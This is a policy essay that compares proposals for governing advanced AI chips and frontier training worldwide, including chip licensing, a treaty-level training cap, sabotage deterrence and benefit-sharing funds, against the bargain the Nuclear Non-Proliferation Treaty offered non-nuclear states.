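*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identified the chips and the buyer. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, sealed cameras would show that the chips were still there, and software built into a chip could disable it if it entered a country where it was not allowed.

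Hendrycks and colleagues aim these measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The measures appeal to other governments because nobody is safe if terrorists can use AI to design a virus. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded to guard its chips for the same reason the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

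This may be a good enough offer for China, which has its own chips and enemies. It is a weaker offer for Malaysia, which would bear the cost of inspections but get roughly the same protection if only its neighbours accepted them. The non-proliferation chapter contains no technical aid, no right to buy chips and no forum for complaints. The phrase "negotiated benefit-sharing" appears only in the conclusion, as part of a possible later project in which several countries would supervise the slow development of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks).

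Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The case for such a ban is strong, but the ban would hurt countries with few chips, because open-weight models are the one part of advanced AI they can get without anyone's permission. It would hurt them more if the banned models were also the best at ordinary work.

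Under this strategy, the United States and China would each hold back because the other could sabotage its AI projects, by hacking a data centre or, in the extreme, bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Brazil might be safer if the threat of sabotage worked, but it could not make that threat itself. It would also have no pledge to cite if the threat failed, because neither country would have promised restraint.

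### A cap on training in every country

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead and every other state to join. The proposal rests on the view that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

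The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, used about three times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Members would also have to stop research that could make advanced AI possible with less computing power.

To make the cap enforceable, members would put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites under monitoring. That is a TPP of

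16 × 15,824 = 253,184,

about a forty-seventh of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not break the ban quickly. A hospital with a dozen H100s could keep them in its basement. With twenty, it would have to move them to a declared site.

In return, members could keep using existing AI and would have access to chips for permitted purposes. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Non-members could not own or operate without supervision any chips that might lead to superintelligence. They would face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

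Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. Their cap would apply equally to Google and a start-up in Jakarta from the day the treaty came into force, whereas Article VI of the NPT only obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate. But the United States and China would keep control of the institutions. They would be the first members of the executive council, each with a veto, and would decide whether to admit anyone else. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The draft's commentary compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, most of them from non-nuclear-weapon states.

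Whether this is a good bargain for Brazil depends on how large the shared danger is, as it does for any mutual limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, and many experts put the risk at around that level.

Other 2025 proposals share parts of this design. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" combining limits built into chips, a worldwide chip registry and production quotas. They cite the NPT as a model, but all the mechanisms they list are restrictions or checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes a trade incentive. States certified as safe would restrict trade in AI products with states that were not, much as the EU keeps non-compliant AI systems out of its market. It also suggests that sharing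 AI resources could attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI.

### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the benefits that rich countries could share into three kinds: the means of developing AI (such as chips, data and training for engineers), access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. Rich countries could offer any of these as a reward for joining a safety agreement, an arrangement that Dennis and colleagues call a "Grand Bargain".

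The proposed benefits differ in how much independence they give. A country with its own chips and engineers can choose which AI systems to build. One with subsidised access to an American model can use AI in its schools immediately, but depends on an American company to keep the service running. Cash is the most flexible, but a government can't spend it on chips unless it can get a licence for them.

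Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for sharing from the recipients' side in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that restrictions with no supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud companies and unmonitored models, and that subsidised access to monitored cloud computing would keep more users where auditors could see them. Gomes would prefer to let open-weight models circulate widely, with safeguards in the chips that run them and an international body similar to the IAEA.

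### Comparison with the NPT's offers

The table compares each design with the NPT's three offers to its non-nuclear members.

| Design | Place in a common agreement | Help with civilian uses | Limits on the leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Vote at conferences, right to leave | Promised, with no set amount | Duty to negotiate disarmament |
| Chips for Peace | Membership, with recipients helping to write the terms | Duty on the members that gain most | Safety standards |
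| Secure Chips Agreement | Certification by an agency | Chip imports, some benefit-sharing | Ban on excessively risky training |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None | Only in a possible later project | Threat of sabotage |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Membership under American and Chinese vetoes | Access for permitted uses | Fixed cap on training |

O'Keefe and Belfield would bind the United States to safety rules, but neither would make it give up its lead. An American company whose model passed the tests could then build one ten times larger. Their proposals therefore omit the part of Article VI that mattered most to governments in 1968, the suggestion that the inequality was temporary. Only Scher and colleagues would limit how far the leading states could advance AI, and they offer other countries the least say in running the agreement.

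O'Keefe foresees a further gap in the safety rules. He thinks his plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI, because governments may be reluctant to regulate their own military projects or may go easy on a favoured national company. The NPT has a similar gap, since the nuclear-weapon states never had to open their arsenals to inspectors.

### Whether the benefits would be large enough

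Belfield mentions a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. If, for illustration, this meant 1 per cent of the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026, it would raise about $6.7 billion a year, more than forty times what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme had in 2024.

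Divided equally among 150 countries, that is about $45 million each. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $45 million would buy some 1,400 chips a year, not counting buildings and electricity. A country of 30 million people would need about ten times as many for light use of a large model. For an economy the size of Malaysia's, an eight-month delay in adopting AI might cost $1.5 billion a year, and $45 million is 3 per cent of that. So even a generous fund would matter a good deal to Tanzania but hardly at all to the countries whose cooperation Washington most needs.

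Those countries would want chips more than aid, so Belfield's offer of reliable imports may be worth more to them than O'Keefe's list of benefits. O'Keefe says only that the benefits would have to be ambitious. Wealthy countries' record on foreign aid is not encouraging, since Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

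They also consider whether sharing is unnecessary because AI is spreading anyway. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month. That was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast. About a third of the world's people still had no reliable internet access, so cheap models would not reach everyone. If AI does spread without help, poorer countries will be better off, but they will have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access they expect to have next year anyway.

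### Promises that cannot be enforced

A country that accepts limits today in return for benefits later has to trust the supplier to deliver them. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical, since no court can compel a rich state to keep an aid promise. A broken promise could leave the recipient worse off than before if it had planned its hospitals or schools around a service that then disappeared. They say any scheme would need ways to hold donors to their commitments, but leave most of the detail open.

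Another of their ideas, an international fund that could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to its members, may help more than they claim. Once the fund owned the shares, its income would not depend on a yearly vote in Congress and would rise with the value of the companies. The United States could still freeze or tax the fund's holdings, but that would be a hostile step, whereas a donor can end ordinary aid by doing nothing.

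O'Keefe's penalty for breaking the rules is expulsion. This works well against a state that imports its chips but badly against the United States, which controls them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying American companies if the United States broke the agreement, but neither is likely to try, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and the Netherlands is a NATO ally.

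### Recipients who defect

Belfield observes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. This is a partial answer to O'Keefe's warning about states that leave with what they have received. Suppose a member receives $100 million worth of chips each year, and chips lose 40 per cent of their value annually. The value of its stock just after a delivery settles at

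100 ÷ 0.4 = $250 million.

If a state with $250 million of chips defects and receives no more, and its chips lose 40% of their value each year, they will be worth 250 × 0.6³, or $54 million, after three years. Had it stayed, it would still have chips worth $250 million. A state that wants a modern AI industry would therefore lose a lot by leaving. But this loss would not deter a government that wants to train one dangerous model in the next six months, and the calculation does not apply to model weights, which a defector can copy without limit.

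Suppliers could avoid the problem by providing access to AI without handing anything over. Dennis and colleagues describe arrangements in which foreign users reach a model through its developer's computers, and the developer can cut them off. This protects the supplier if the recipient breaks the agreement, but leaves the recipient exposed if the supplier breaks it. Kenya, for example, would be more secure with a chip in Nairobi than with an account at a California company, because the United States would find it harder to cut off Kenya's use of the chip. That loss of control also makes supplying the chip riskier for the United States.

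Chips might ease this conflict if they could prove what they were computing without revealing private data, or could block forbidden work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that software updates could add useful, though imperfect, location checks and locks to chips like the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the main treaty proposals, including Belfield's and the Compute Pause Button, depend on mechanisms that are not yet reliable enough for governments to use. Both views can be right, because a rough location check can catch a smuggler, but a treaty between rivals needs evidence that a hostile government could not fake. Scher and colleagues accept this and would begin with on-site inspectors.

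### Why Washington would give up its discretion

Some supporters of *Chips for Peace* still wonder what the United States would gain from it. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment in Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, warns that countries could take American technology and contribute nothing, or use it against the United States. But it argues that if Washington does not make the first offer, China will make one and build its own alliance. O'Keefe similarly thinks that a credible promise of shared prosperity would compete with China's development programmes. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could win customers for American companies and help in enforcing export controls.

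These are good reasons to supply other countries with AI, but weaker reasons to accept a binding duty to do so, because the United States can pursue the same aims through deals like the one with the United Arab Emirates and keep the right to change its mind. It would have a stronger reason if Japan, Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to keep enforcing the controls without a say in them, because it would need their agreement as it needed West Germany's signature in 1968. O'Keefe expects these partners to ask for formal procedures as their cooperation becomes more important.

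The United States may have another reason to offer a bargain soon, because its leverage is greatest while nobody else can make comparable chips. If officials expect that lead to shrink, they have an incentive to trade some of their discretion for lasting rules while other governments still want American chips. They have less reason to act now if they expect the lead to last.

### China inside or outside

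O'Keefe leaves the question of Chinese membership open, but says his plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and remained outside. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The comment in Harvard JOLT Digest recommends inviting any country that might become technologically independent, even if it does not share American values, because excluded countries could form a rival bloc.

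Scher and colleagues consider Chinese membership essential. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

A group without China would be easier to form, since it could grow out of the present export controls. But once Chinese companies had chips to spare, any dissatisfied member could turn to them instead. Including China would remove that alternative, as Soviet support for the NPT did for nuclear technology, but the United States would have to abandon the main purpose of its chip controls, which is to keep China behind. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think that whoever wins the race will lose control of the result, but a government that does not share this fear has little reason to agree.

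### What governments have said

The United States made its clearest statement on global AI governance in a vote on military AI. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution that urged states to address the risks of military AI and arranged three days of talks for 2026. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

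Neither O'Keefe's nor Belfield's plan was before the committee, but a government that sees three days of talks as a step towards centralised control is unlikely to welcome an agency with inspectors. The same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on the dangers of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

Governments have been more open to sharing benefits when doing so places no limits on them. In 2024, President Biden's State Department announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles. Dennis and colleagues interpret both as partly attempts to win allies.

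The proposers acknowledge that their plans have limited support. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They would start with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, then add the restrictions later if governments became more alarmed. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will exists, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to establish.
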